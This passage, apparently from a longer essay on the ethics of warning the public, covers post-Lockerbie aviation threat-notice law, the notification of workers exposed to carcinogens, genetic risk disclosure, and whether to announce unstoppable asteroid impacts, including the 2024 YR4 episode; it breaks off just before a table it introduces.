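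The Aviation Security Improvement Act became law in November 1990. In *Aviation Security*, the families' organisation, Victims of Pan Am Flight 103, credits the Act with implementing the Commission's recommendations. The Act's rules on threats are now section 44905 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Information about threats to civil aviation*, which assigns most of the duties to the head of the Transportation Security Administration.

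Subsection (c) requires the President to develop guidelines for public notice "in appropriate cases". The officials who decide must consider how specific and credible the threat is, whether they can counter it, whether an announcement would expose intelligence sources, and whether to cancel flights instead. Under paragraph (2)(F), they must also consider whether the people on board could make themselves safer after hearing the warning. This ability is only one consideration, and nothing in the list prevents officials from announcing a threat that passengers can do little about.

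Under subsection (e), by contrast, exposure alone determines who must be included in a warning. Officials may warn selected travellers "only if the threat applies only to those travelers". If the threat concerns one flight, they can warn only the people booked on it. If it concerns every Pan Am flight from Frankfurt, they cannot warn only the diplomats, even if the diplomats would find it easiest to change their plans.

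This is weaker than the exposure criterion, which would require a warning to everyone at risk. Under subsection (e), officials who warn some travellers must warn all those to whom the threat applies, but they can comply by warning none of them. Subsection (f) calls for procedures to minimise the number of people with access to threat information, as long as this does not interfere with security work or with notice to the public and crews.

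Subsection (d) provides for telling crew members separately, although they face the same danger as the passengers. This is justified because a crew can search the cabin or divert the aircraft, which protects everyone on board. It would be favouritism if the reason were to let a pilot stay at home.

### Cancelling the flight instead

Under subsection (b), officials must cancel a flight or series of flights once they decide that they cannot adequately protect it. Cancellation protects people who would not have heard a warning or would not have believed it. It also removes the question of whom to tell, because nobody remains exposed.

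It is not clear how this fits the Commission's example of the Madrid flights. The Commission would have let them go ahead with a public warning, even though security would probably have missed the bomb. A strict reading of subsection (b) would ground all 50 flights. Officials might avoid that result because the words "to the extent feasible" qualify the level of safety the law demands, and because the duty arises only after someone has decided that protection is inadequate. Subsection (c) also treats cancellation as something officials may choose instead of a public notice.

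Cancelling a flight has drawbacks that a warning avoids. It takes the choice away from passengers who would accept the risk, perhaps to reach a dying parent, and it lets attackers cause some of the disruption they want without a bomb. These drawbacks are easier to justify for one flight than for a month of flights. In 1990 the FAA said it had never used its power to cancel a flight, though airlines had agreed to cancel some on its recommendation.

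### Equal danger and equal claims

The argument for equal treatment is that everyone due to fly through Frankfurt faced the same threat, and a diplomat had no stronger claim to survive than a student. Sharing a notice takes little effort, so an agency that warns its own staff but not other travellers acts as if the other travellers' lives mattered less. This is especially hard to defend when the people who decide to keep a threat secret are the ones the private warning protects, because they face none of the danger that the secrecy creates.

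People can be treated equally without all receiving the same information. A security officer at Frankfurt who reads the bulletin and searches more bags makes every passenger safer, while a diplomat who reads it and changes planes protects only himself. The fairness of a selective warning depends on whether its recipients may use it to protect everyone at risk or only themselves. The same distinction applies when an AI developer briefs banks or infrastructure operators before the public.

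But a strict rule of equality could get people killed. Suppose a bomb is on a plane with 250 people booked, and an official has time to phone ten of them. Her calls would save those ten. If she stays silent because she can't reach the other 240, the ten die too, and the 240 gain nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making people equal only by making some of them worse off.

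In that situation she should make the calls. Subsection (e) has no exception for an official who is running out of time, which seems a defect. Equality still matters in deciding which ten people to call, so she should choose whoever is quickest to reach, or choose at random, and not start with her colleagues.

The calls may also save fewer people than they seem to, because if the airline resells the ten seats, ten other people will die instead. Flight 103 had never been fully booked, so a vacated seat would probably have stayed empty. But on a full flight before Christmas, a private warning might only shift the danger to whoever bought the seat.

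In the Helsinki case, unlike the case of the ten telephone calls, there was time to warn everyone. Two weeks passed between the FAA's bulletin and the bombing, and the government could have told every traveller through the press, but a policy stopped it. Being allowed to warn insiders can reduce the pressure on an institution in that position to warn everyone else.

A small change in that pressure could save more lives than private warnings do. In a hypothetical case where each credible threat puts 250 people at risk, officials who are free to warn their colleagues might publicise one threat in five and tell only ten colleagues about each of the others. An average of 58 people would then hear about each threat. If a ban on private warnings led the same officials to publicise 23.2% of threats instead of 20%, the average would be the same, and any higher share would warn more people.

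It is uncertain whether a ban has this effect. Staff at the Moscow embassy posted the notice partly because they could not justify knowing about the threat when others did not, which offers some support. But discomfort can also lead officials to tell fewer people, and the Commission responded to the episode by urging agencies to reduce access to threat information to a minimum. When it reported, the FAA and the State and Transportation departments had never publicly announced a terrorist threat to civil aviation. The ban is therefore much easier to defend alongside a working system for public warnings, because without one it may only leave insiders as uninformed as passengers.

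### "No double standard"

In August 1989 the U.S. State Department told its posts that "no double standard or appearance of one can exist" in its warnings. After the 1990 Act it extended similar rules to threats outside aviation. *Consular Information Program, Messages for U.S. Citizens, and the No Double Standard* (2012), part of the department's manual, set out the general rule that if the department shares important threat information with official Americans, it should make the same or similar information available to private Americans to whom the threat also applies. The rule applied to telephone calls and emails as well as formal notices.

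The 2012 edition allowed some selective warnings. If attackers were targeting one company's employees, an embassy could warn only that company. It could also inform people who might help investigate or counter a threat. Diplomats were normally not supposed to name threatened hotels or list approved ones, because attackers might then change targets, as Kyd worried they would with airlines.

The policy's wording has varied in strength. The manual used "should", but OSAC's *2016 State Department Travel Advisories* (2019) used "must". OSAC is the council through which the department shares security information with American companies. The policy was still in force in March 2026, during the war with Iran. A cable ordering every US diplomatic post to review its security also reminded them to share credible threats with US citizens because of the policy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's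 *U.S. tells all its embassies to 'immediately' review security after strikes* (2026).

The 2012 manual extends the equality only to Americans, whereas subsection (e) of the aviation law covers travellers of any nationality. A government may owe its own citizens more effort, such as emailing those who have registered with an embassy, but that is no reason to keep the warning from others, since a bomb in a hotel lobby endangers guests of every nationality.

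## Workers and families told of health risks they cannot reduce

A traveller who hears of a bomb threat can take another flight, but a worker who breathed in asbestos twenty years ago can't get it out of his lungs. In the 1980s Americans argued about whether the government should tell such workers what its researchers had learned about their chances of disease. Families with a history of Alzheimer's or Huntington's disease face a similar question about their genes. Many of these people have wanted a warning even when it could not help them escape harm.

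### Study subjects whom nobody had told

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research centre for workplace hazards, does some of its studies entirely from records, so its researchers may find that workers at certain plants die of cancer unusually often without speaking to any of them. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Notifying Workers at Risk of Occupational Disease* (1987) that by 1977 NIOSH had identified between 200,000 and 250,000 surviving workers through 66 such studies and had not notified them individually.

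NIOSH told a Senate committee that it had not solved the practical problems of notifying each worker and had to consider the cost. Notified workers would also need medical check-ups, which were not its responsibility. Finally, it saw a problem in notifying people when doctors had no effective way to detect their disease early, a reason close to the capacity criterion.

Government lawyers advised in 1982 that NIOSH had no legal duty to notify the workers. In 1983 an ethics committee at the CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, concluded that NIOSH had an ethical duty to do so, particularly when it alone had clear evidence that an exposure caused disease. The committee accepted that medicine could not help some workers and that the news might harm others, but it still thought the aim should be "to enhance individual knowledge even if the individual may potentially suffer from it" (quoted in *High-Risk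 Worker Notification*, Needleman's 1990 review for NIOSH).

The committee was right to stress exclusive knowledge. Unlike a patient who can ask a doctor about side effects, a retired dye worker can't ask for the results of a study he has never heard of.

### What the letters did for the workers

In 1981 NIOSH wrote to people who had worked at a chemical plant in Augusta, Georgia, between the 1940s and the early 1970s. The plant had exposed them to beta-naphthylamine, a dye chemical that causes bladder cancer, and they had about four times the usual risk of the disease. Most were black men in unskilled, badly paid, non-union jobs. The letters reached 849 of the 1,385 workers. Counts of participants in the free medical programme range from 655 in the General Accounting Office's report to 749 in Ringen's *The Case for Worker Notification*.

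Researchers eventually confirmed 14 cases of bladder cancer in the group. They learned of four from death certificates, and local doctors were already treating seven, so the first round of screening found only three. More cases were likely, because those found so far had taken an average of 21 years to appear. Needleman cites an estimate that early detection could cut deaths from bladder cancer by 13%. The Augusta workers could therefore do something about their risk by getting tested, even though they could not undo the exposure.

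Workers elsewhere could do less about their risk. Lung cancer is hard to treat, so stopping smoking was one of the most useful things that glass workers exposed to asbestos in Port Allegany, Pennsylvania, could do. The share who smoked fell only from 35% in 1979 to about 30% in 1984. In Cloquet, Minnesota, nobody attended the three stop-smoking programmes that health officials arranged for people exposed to asbestos at a wallboard factory. Doctors generally thought that finding leukaemia early changed neither the treatment nor the outcome.

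A letter alone may achieve very little. New Jersey's health department had screening data on about 200 foundry and ceramics workers exposed to silica dust, perhaps 20 to 30 of whom had abnormal X-rays. It sent out results, advice and a telephone number, and received no calls.

### The fight over a national programme

In October 1987 the House of Representatives passed the *High Risk Occupational Disease Notification and Prevention Act of 1987*. A board would have identified groups of workers at high risk, and NIOSH would have written to each member. The bill would have required employers to pay for medical monitoring if the exposure had happened at their own workplace, and barred them from discriminating against notified workers. NIOSH estimated that notification alone would cost $33 a worker.

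Unions and public health groups supported the bill, as did a few companies, including General Electric and IBM. Most of industry opposed it. Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* predicted "substantial litigation" and enormous costs. Opponents also argued that early detection didn't help with many diseases, that the letters would frighten people, and that existing chemical labelling rules already gave workers enough information. But someone who retired years ago won't see the labels, and they describe a hazard without stating a person's chance of disease.

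The bill's supporters disagreed about why it mattered. Senator Howard Metzenbaum, who introduced it in the Senate, spoke of human misery and medical bills in a speech quoted in Multinational Monitor (1988), and added, "It does not have to happen." Ringen, who had worked on the pilot projects, called it a "utilitarian error" to treat medical benefit as the essential justification, and appealed instead to workers' right to self-determination. The bill was closer to Metzenbaum's view, because it required the board to give priority to the groups most likely to benefit from health checks or counselling. Giving them priority is sensible when the budget is limited, since people with treatable diseases lose most by waiting, but it doesn't justify never writing to the rest.

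The fear of lawsuits came largely from Augusta, where 171 workers sued for more than $335 million. The company settled 120 of the claims for about $500,000, or $4,200 each, and the courts dismissed the others. Connor, in *The Politics of the Worker-Notification Bill*, made General Electric's case that valid claims should succeed and that lawyers would not bother with worthless ones. He was probably too optimistic about lawyers, since a company may pay a few thousand dollars to settle a weak claim. But he was right that valid claims should succeed, and an employer that exposed people to a carcinogen has no right to keep this from them to avoid being sued.

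Senators Dan Quayle and Orrin Hatch filibustered the bill, and on 29 March 1988 the Senate failed to end the debate. Supporters reintroduced it in 1989, but it was still in committee when Needleman wrote her review.

### How the workers took the news

Needleman found that opponents often predicted anxiety and depression but offered little evidence. Psychologists tested 140 people in Augusta one month and seven months after their screening and found no sign that the programme had caused mental illness or family breakdown. In Port Allegany, 133 participants were assessed several years later and were no more stressed than 137 workers with no asbestos exposure. About 90% of the workers there said they wanted to know about such risks.

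Both studies could have missed people who found the news so upsetting that they stayed away. A study in Cloquet is more useful here because it included 53 people who had skipped the screening as well as 247 who had attended. Most said they had worried when they first heard, mainly about their future health. Those who worried more were more likely to attend, the opposite of what one would expect if fear had kept people away.

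Some notified workers did suffer, often because of what other people did with the information. One Augusta worker's employer suspended him until he was screened, and a bank told another that being in the high-risk group had lowered his credit rating. In Louisville, Kentucky, a company moved workers with liver abnormalities away from vinyl chloride to a plant that made wooden pallets. Their hourly pay stayed the same, but they lost overtime, and colleagues called the new plant "skid row". Later tests showed that vinyl chloride had not caused some of the abnormalities. Researchers blamed the workers' distress mainly on their lost status and job prospects. These harms are a strong reason for confidentiality and job protection, but a weak reason for not telling workers about their risk.

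### A trial of telling people about a gene

Between 2000 and 2003, researchers in Boston, Cleveland and New York ran a better test of whether bad news causes distress. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of this trial, called REVEAL. The trial tested the APOE gene of 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's. One variant of the gene, ε4, raises the risk of the disease. The researchers randomly chose 111 people to receive their results and 51 not to. Counsellors had told all of them beforehand that the test offered no medical benefit.

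Over the following year the two groups had almost identical average scores for anxiety (4.5 for those who received results and 4.4 for the others) and depression (8.8 and 8.7). The researchers also measured distress about the test on a scale from 0 to 75, where 20 or more may indicate a significant problem. The 53 people who learned that they carried ε4 averaged 8.5, those who learned that they did not averaged 4.8, and people without results averaged a little over 7. The carriers' distress was highest at six weeks, when they averaged 9.4. The trial was too small to rule out a clinically meaningful difference between them and the people without results at that point.

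Not receiving results bothered some participants more. Eight of the 51 people who did not receive them withdrew from the study, compared with six of the 111 who did.

All these people had volunteered, and nearly half of the 301 who had an introductory telephone interview were never randomly assigned. The researchers screened out people with high depression scores. Participants had spent almost 17 years in education on average, and 94% were white. The trial may also have been too small to detect rare but serious harm. None of the participants whose scores raised concern blamed the test, but even if the test seriously harmed none of the 53 carriers, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 18.

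Everyone in the group without results also saw a chart of the risk for people with an affected parent, so the trial did not compare knowledge with complete ignorance. REVEAL therefore supports giving further details to screened volunteers who already know that they may be in danger. The studies of notified workers are less rigorous but provide better evidence about people who receive a letter they never asked for.

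### Why people want to know what they cannot change

Someone who can't prevent a disease can still prepare for it. A worker can retire early, save for his family, make peace with his brother or claim compensation while well enough to deal with a lawyer. A person at risk of Huntington's, an incurable inherited brain disease, can decide whether to have children and how to avoid passing it on. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* describes a study of people who had tested positive, in which more than half chose to have children using genetic testing before birth or before an embryo was implanted, and 35% decided to have no more children.

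A defender of the capacity criterion could accept this and count more kinds of loss. The formula for harm averted would no longer put the share of loss that action prevents at zero, because a decade wasted on saving for retirement is also a loss. This reasonable amendment justifies many warnings that a count of deaths would not, but it requires the warner to predict how each person would respond. If NIOSH doesn't warn a dye worker because it thinks he would not retire early, it has made a decision about his retirement that he didn't know he had to make.

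It is harder to say what the worker loses by not being told if he would have kept the same job, the same savings and the same quarrel with his brother anyway. One answer is that he was still wrong about his own life, and somebody who knew better let him stay wrong. He would have had more control over his life if he had weighed the risk and stayed because he liked the job. This difference seems too important to ignore, though a serious risk of harm from the news could outweigh it.

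The value of the news also depends on how much it changes a person's expectations. Each child of a parent with Huntington's has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and a test can show whether they did. A fourfold risk of cancer changes expectations much less if the ordinary risk is small. If the ordinary risk were 2%, for example, it would rise to 8%, and few people would retire early because of that. They might still want to know, but the need to plan is a weaker reason to tell them.

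Researchers sometimes have even less to offer. *Sharing Unexpected Biomarker Results with Study Participants* describes a study that found high levels of PFOA, an industrial chemical, in the blood of some girls. The researchers did not know how to remove the chemical, what it would do to the girls or whether the exposure was continuing. They told the families anyway and explained what they did not know, because they thought the families should make their own decisions. In Italy's Veneto region, residents exposed to similar chemicals took legal action to get their blood tested. One resident interviewed for *Health and Psychological Concerns of Communities Affected by Per- and Poly-Fluoroalkyl Substances* called it "inconceivable" to deny people that knowledge.

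### The right not to know

By contrast, *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 primer for physicians, reports that fewer than 20% of at-risk people without symptoms ask for a predictive test, mainly because no treatment can slow the disease. Many people at risk seem to apply something like the capacity criterion to themselves. Some may also avoid the test for financial reasons, since British insurers can ask for the result when a customer wants more than £500,000 of cover.

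Others worry about the effect on their children, fear a bad result or simply decide not to know, according to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026). If people have an interest in running their own lives, that interest must include a right not to know. A woman who wants to enjoy her forties without thinking about when she might fall ill is as much in charge of her life as her sister who takes the test. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* (2024) points out that researchers have largely neglected people who avoid testing, so it is uncertain whether the choice makes her happier.

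But she already knows about her family's disease and where to find a clinic, and is choosing not to learn the details. The Augusta workers had no such choice before the letters arrived. The low uptake of Huntington's tests therefore supports letting people refuse a personal result, but it is much weaker evidence about whether to hide the existence of a risk from them.

It is hard to offer people a warning they can refuse. Anyone who receives a letter asking "Do you want to know whether your old job may give you cancer?" has already learned most of what they might have preferred not to hear. An agency could first announce that it has health findings about certain workplaces, then give personal details to people who ask. This protects those who would rather not know, but it will miss people who have moved away or don't realise that the announcement concerns them.

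Mistakes are also hard to correct in either direction, because a warner cannot take back unwelcome news or give back the years someone would have spent differently had they known sooner. For a serious and well-established risk, notice seems the better default, because people must know a risk exists before they can ask for details or refuse them. The case for notice is weaker when the evidence is poor or when the warner has good reason to expect severe distress.

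A private test result can also reveal a relative's risk. If a woman tests positive for the Huntington's mutation that her grandfather had, her result shows that her parent on that side carries it too, even if that parent did not want to know. Families can sometimes manage this by keeping the result quiet, but a whole country cannot.

### When everybody shares the danger

Some of these reasons for knowing also apply to a catastrophe that could kill most people, such as a large asteroid impact or an AI catastrophe, but others are weaker when everyone faces the same danger.

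| Reason or safeguard | One person's disease | A catastrophe that could kill most people |
|---|---|---|
| Making peace with others | Possible while the person is well | Possible while there is time |
| Deciding about children | Matters most if they could inherit the disease | Matters to all prospective parents, since their children would share the danger |
| Saving for the family | Helps those who survive | May be useless, because the family may die too |
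| Claiming compensation | Possible if an employer or company is to blame | Probably worthless afterwards |
| Counselling | Available in a clinic | Impossible to provide for everyone |
| Refusing the news | Often possible, especially for details | Very difficult once the news is public |

The reassuring results from REVEAL do not easily apply to warnings of a catastrophe. Its participants had a 90-minute group session and met a counsellor individually, and researchers followed them for a year. Someone who learns of a catastrophic risk from a headline gets none of this support. But banks and employers would have little reason to single anyone out over a danger that everyone shares, so the stigma that hurt workers in Louisville would mostly disappear.

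The biggest difference is that a government issuing a public warning has to choose between people who want to know and people who don't. A clinic can tell one sister in the Huntington's family and not the other, but a government cannot announce an approaching disaster to only one of them. It can keep the announcement brief and leave the details for people who look them up, which protects the reluctant sister a little, though she will still hear that the danger exists.

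Her wish deserves weight, but it usually should not decide the matter. If the government stays silent to spare her, the other sister has no clinic to visit and no way to find out. People who want to know may also use what they learn for everyone's benefit. In Cloquet, a union publicised the asbestos exposure and pressed the company for the names of its former workers. The state eventually sued for the lists, and the legislature paid to screen more than 1,100 former employees and 451 spouses. Few of them could have done much about their exposure on their own, but the publicity helped them get medical checks they might otherwise never have had.

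## Asteroid impacts: whether to announce what nobody can prevent

A retired dye worker who hears about his cancer risk can at least see a doctor or claim compensation. Neither would help someone who learned that a ten-kilometre-wide asteroid would hit the Earth next month. In February 2003 Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US government, told a scientific meeting in Denver that if people can't do anything about a warning, "there is no point in issuing a warning at all".

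### What Sommer argued

The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'* left Sommer's conditions out of the headline but quoted them in the story. He was talking mainly about an asteroid that would cause extinction, that nobody could intercept, and that left no time to evacuate people. In that case, he argued, "ignorance for the populace is bliss", because a warning would save nobody, and the public and policymakers might do damage by overreacting before the asteroid arrived.

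In one of the quoted remarks, Sommer went further, saying that high uncertainty gives officials an opportunity to "spin the problem to avoid global panic", but an uncertain impact is not an inevitable one. So the press didn't invent the case for secrecy. *The Time Is Now* (Dye, 2003) reported that his remarks angered so many people that he stopped giving interviews on the subject.

His longer work is much more about false alarms. When astronomers first spot an asteroid, they know its path only roughly and may be unable to rule out an impact with Earth. Further observations nearly always show that it will miss. In his dissertation, *Astronomical Odds*, Sommer (2004) built a cost-benefit model that included the public's response to impact warnings. He also concluded that people who warn of a hazard should not stand to benefit from the warning, which poses a problem for astronomers seeking money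 for telescopes.

Sommer presented the argument at a conference in California in February 2004. According to the NASA scientist David Morrison's notes in *NEO News (02/27/04) Planetary Defense Part 3* (2004), Sommer said that a warning has little social value unless there is some way to reduce the danger, and that false warnings have costs but no benefits. He also said that even a tiny fall in world output would outweigh the direct benefits of reducing the hazard.

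Rough arithmetic supports him, at least for smaller asteroids. *Dealing with the Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Harris and colleagues, 2003), a chapter that Sommer helped write, put the average person's risk of dying in an impact at about one in a million per year. The risk from tsunamis caused by smaller asteroids was about a tenth of that. In a population of six billion, those tsunamis would kill an average of 600 people a year, although nearly all the deaths would occur in a few years. *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (Chapman, 2003) cites an estimate that disasters cost several million dollars per death. At $3 million per death, the average loss is $1.8 billion a year, less than 0.005% of the world economy at the time. False alarms that reduced economic output by 0.005% would therefore cost more than the tsunamis.

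Nobody knew whether false alarms would slow the economy. Sommer varied the public's response in his model to see how much it mattered. This was sensible because no confirmed warning of a near-term impact had yet lasted more than 24 hours. Morrison and colleagues noted that no researcher had modelled how many warnings to expect.

Sommer listed three ways to reduce the harm from false alarms: control the information, restrict the surveys, or reassure the public by demonstrating an ability to stop an asteroid. His dissertation examined the last. He thought that even an ineffective defence could help, and pointed to the Patriot missiles that America sent to Israel in 1991, which calmed people without intercepting any Iraqi missiles. Such reassurance works only while people don't know how poor the defence is, so it has some of the same problems as secrecy.

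### Why silence follows from the capacity criterion

The capacity criterion alone leads to Sommer's conclusion about the inevitable impact, because nobody can reduce the harm. Everyone on Earth is like the patient on the ventilator below the dam, so even a small drawback to warning them would be a reason to keep quiet.

One objection to this argument is that averting harm isn't the only reason to warn people, and the workers and families who wanted news of risks they couldn't reduce are evidence for that. But most of the replies to Sommer accepted that only averting harm could justify a warning. They disputed how much harm the warning would do, how much harm silence would do, or the claim that nobody could do anything.

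### Whether a warned public would panic

Lee Clarke, a Rutgers University sociologist who studies disasters, told the same Denver meeting that five decades of research on earthquakes, tornadoes, plane crashes and other disasters had found that "people rarely lose control". Space Daily's *The Human Dimesions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003) also reports his warning that officials who withhold information for fear of hysteria may lose the public's trust and ruin their own disaster plans.

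Clarke told Dye that people in disasters mostly help each other, and that the first rescuers are usually ordinary people who pull others out of a damaged building or a crashed plane. A year later he urged astronomers to drop panic as an issue, especially as an excuse for withholding information. Some astronomers had taken panic for granted. Chapman, Durda and Gold began the summary of *The Comet/Asteroid Impact Hazard* (2001) by saying that the threat of an impact could create public panic.

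Clarke defined panic as disorganised flight and antisocial behaviour, and the American disasters he relied on are good evidence that both are rare. They are weaker evidence of how people would behave if told that they would all die in six months, because people in a burning building can still look for an exit or help a neighbour. Clarke added that people can follow plans in a calamity only if plans exist, and no country had one for an asteroid.

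A warning could do considerable harm even if nobody panicked. Some of the harms Sommer describes could come from calm people leaving their jobs or putting off an investment. SpaceNews reported that a workshop in Irvine, California, where Sommer and Clarke both spoke, listed an economic slowdown and a lower quality of life among the likely harms of advance warning. The workshop also suggested that warnings could do harm if they were routinely false or if people thought that nothing could be done. Clarke's research therefore removes panic, the most dramatic harm, from the case against warning, but the size of the other harms remains uncertain.

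### What secrecy would cost

Secrecy can also make people distrust later warnings. Benny Peiser, an anthropologist in Liverpool who ran an email newsletter about asteroids, complained within days that the Denver remarks had caused another crisis of credibility for asteroid researchers and that conspiracy theorists were gloating over the headlines. Those remarks were only one analyst's hypothetical suggestion. A real cover-up would presumably do far more damage if it came to light, and people might then disbelieve a warning about a smaller asteroid that they could escape.

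Astronomers can also lose trust by publicising too much. Later in 2003 a British information centre publicised the asteroid 2003 QQ47, which had a one in 909,000 chance of hitting the Earth. Peiser called this "an ill-timed and unnecessary media campaign" in remarks that a NASA website reproduced. His two complaints are consistent, since astronomers can be open about their data without sending journalists every tiny probability.

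Secrecy would also be very hard to keep, because anyone with a good telescope can look at an asteroid. When a survey finds a possible near-Earth object, the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts posts its expected position on a public web page so that others can find it again. By 2002, more than 80 centres around the world were making these follow-up observations, and much of the work was voluntary. Rankin Studio's *No an Imminent Asteroid or Comet Impact Would Not Be Kept Secret*, whose author works in the field, calls a cover-up impossible.

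That seems right for any asteroid that stays visible for weeks. But a secret can be hard to keep without being wrong to keep, so a government that could keep it would still have to answer Sommer's argument. A government that tries will probably fail, and will then face both the harm caused by the warning and the loss of trust. Even ordinary reticence can look bad. The Space Review carried a complaint that "entirely pointless discretion" about an asteroid called 2004 VD17 had created an unhealthy air of secrecy.

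### Who decides that nothing can be done

Sommer's argument begins with an impact that is certain and unstoppable. Somebody has to judge that it is, and the judgement may be wrong.

On 13 January 2004 the Minor Planet Center posted the expected positions of an object then called AL00667, which a telescope project in New Mexico had recorded four times. Nobody at the Center noticed that the posted path ended at the Earth about a day later. Reiner Stoss, a European amateur, saw that the object was predicted to become 40 times brighter overnight and said so in an online discussion group. Alan Harris, a professional who happened to be reading the group, worked out that this could mean an impact and alerted NASA. One expert there calculated about a one-in-four chance of an impact. If the object was as close as it seemed, it was about 30 metres wide, and astronomers couldn't rule out damage on the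 ground from an object that size.

Clouds covered most of the observatories that might have checked. Brian Warner, an amateur in Colorado with a 20-inch telescope, searched the patch of sky where the object would be if it were going to hit. He found nothing, which ruled out an impact. The object was much farther away, and therefore larger, than the first estimate assumed. The alarm lasted less than half a day and never reached the news. Morrison (2004), in *NEO News (02/19/04) Short warning times (and how to deal with them)*, collected the participants' accounts, including complaints from orbit experts in Arizona and Italy that they never got the data. The Center's policy was to keep observations from a single night private. Afterwards the International Astronomical Union's working group on near-Earth objects recommended that in such cases the raw data go to experts everywhere at once.

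The episode is a good argument for letting many people check a prediction, since one amateur noticed the problem and another resolved it. It is a weaker argument for telling everyone, because coverage on the evening news would not have helped anyone find the asteroid sooner. The Center's director, Brian Marsden, complained that he had needed observations but got "often quite uninformed 'talk'", some of it from professionals.

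A claim that nothing can be done needs wider checking than an orbit does, because astronomers don't have all the relevant knowledge. Engineers might think of a way to deflect the object, and farmers or miners might know how to keep some people alive after the impact. The Irvine workshop discussed scattered underground shelters, each holding more than 500 people, as a way for the species to survive. If those could work, somebody could reduce the harm from even an extinction-level impact. Officials who kept the news to themselves would also decide privately who got a place in a shelter, and would face the same temptation to favour their friends that the Lockerbie inquiry aimed to remove.

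Even a small doubt about whether anyone can be saved can matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill eight billion people and experts are 99.9% sure that nobody can be saved. If, in the remaining 0.1% of cases, an announcement leads someone to find a way to save 1% of the population, it saves 80,000 lives on average. Unrest caused by the announcement might also kill 80,000 people, or one in 100,000, though that figure is just as speculative. But those people would mostly lose a few months of life, while people saved from the asteroid could live for decades. This seems to favour telling people, unless the expected harm from the announcement is much larger than Clarke's research suggests.

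### The rules for announcing an impact

In 2002 the rules were informal. The International Astronomical Union's working group used a threshold of a one-in-a-million chance of impact within the next hundred years, and let whoever had discovered the threat decide whether to publicize it. Most announcements were meant to get other astronomers to look, and informing the public was secondary. Morrison and colleagues saw that this made the threshold hard to set. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms, but it might also lead to fewer observations and so to longer delays in resolving each threat.

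Two international groups now divide the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) consists of observatories and other bodies that find asteroids and calculate their paths, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of space agencies that would plan a deflection. Secure World Foundation's *Security, Policy, and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (2025) describes them as ways to coordinate the assessment of threats and share information about possible responses. These were their thresholds in early 2025:

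| Step | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

Observers see the data first, through the Minor Planet Center. Automated systems at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) then calculate the chance of an impact and publish it, however small, on public lists. If the chance passes 1%, IAWN issues a formal notice, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes it to governments. SMPAG learns of the risk at the same stage. Inside the United States, NASA informs the rest of the federal government, including the emergency managers who would have to warn the states. The National Science & Technology Council's interagency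 report *NEO Impact Threat Protocols* (2021) covers the American arrangements.

Formal notices largely follow the principle of warning those who can act, since they go to bodies that can plan a mission or an evacuation. But the estimated probability of impact is also available to the people exposed. This avoids much of the old difficulty of choosing whom to warn, because an amateur can look up an object with a one in 100,000 chance of impact even though the threshold for notices is 1%.

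If the calculations are sound, 99 out of 100 asteroids announced at a 1% chance of impact will miss, and none of those notices will have been a mistake. SpaceRef's *NEO News (07/25/02) Confusion on 2002 NT7* (2002) likewise noted during an earlier scare that it is normal for a very low probability to fall to zero as more data come in. The public may not see it that way. The B612 Foundation's *New Paper Tackles Misinformation About Asteroid Impacts* (2026) complains that a bus-sized asteroid can still become a "civilization-ending" headline.

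### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The first serious trial of these rules began on 27 December 2024, when a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers estimated that it was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Any impact would occur on 22 December 2032, somewhere along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia.

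| Date | NASA's estimate of the chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | Very small | NASA's public risk list included the asteroid |
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | The estimate passed IAWN's threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issued its notice |
| 7 February | 2.3% | Observations continued |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaked; ESA's was 2.8% |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations began to exclude the Earth |
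| 20 February | 0.28% | The estimate fell below the threshold |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA said there was no significant threat |

Anyone who read the risk lists could have seen the asteroid's estimated chance of impact pass 1% two days before the formal notice. NASA and ESA kept publishing new figures for the public while SMPAG discussed the asteroid in Vienna in early February. SMPAG continued to monitor it and didn't recommend a mission. The estimate never came near the 10% at which governments should start preparing on the ground.

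The rise to 3.1% alarmed some people, but it was to be expected even if the asteroid was going to miss. If the asteroid is equally likely to cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long at any point, and the Earth covers 12,700 kilometres of that line, the chance of an impact is about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. When the line shrinks again and no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

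So officials who had held off for a clearer answer would have waited only four weeks and could have spared the public a scare, but they didn't know that in January. The asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint for ground telescopes until 2028, so the uncertainty might have lasted three years. Waiting would also have meant taking down figures that observers needed. There was no sign of the mass panic that secrecy is supposed to prevent, though this is only modest evidence that warnings don't cause panic, because a 3% chance of an impact nearly eight years away is a much milder message than Sommer's.

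The asteroid could still have hit the Moon, and NASA put the chance of that at 1.7% in late February 2025. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the estimate of its size to about 60 metres, and the chance of a lunar impact rose to 3.8% in April and 4.3% in June. An impact on the Moon would have posed no significant danger to people on the ground, but debris might have threatened satellites, so spacecraft operators had the most reason to follow the figures. After further Webb observations in February 2026, NASA ruled out a lunar impact too.

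### How the size of the asteroid changes the answer

Sommer's argument applies to only a small part of the hazard. The table below gives Chapman's 2003 estimates of the chances and damage of impacts by asteroids and comets of different sizes, with a last column added to show who could do something about each.

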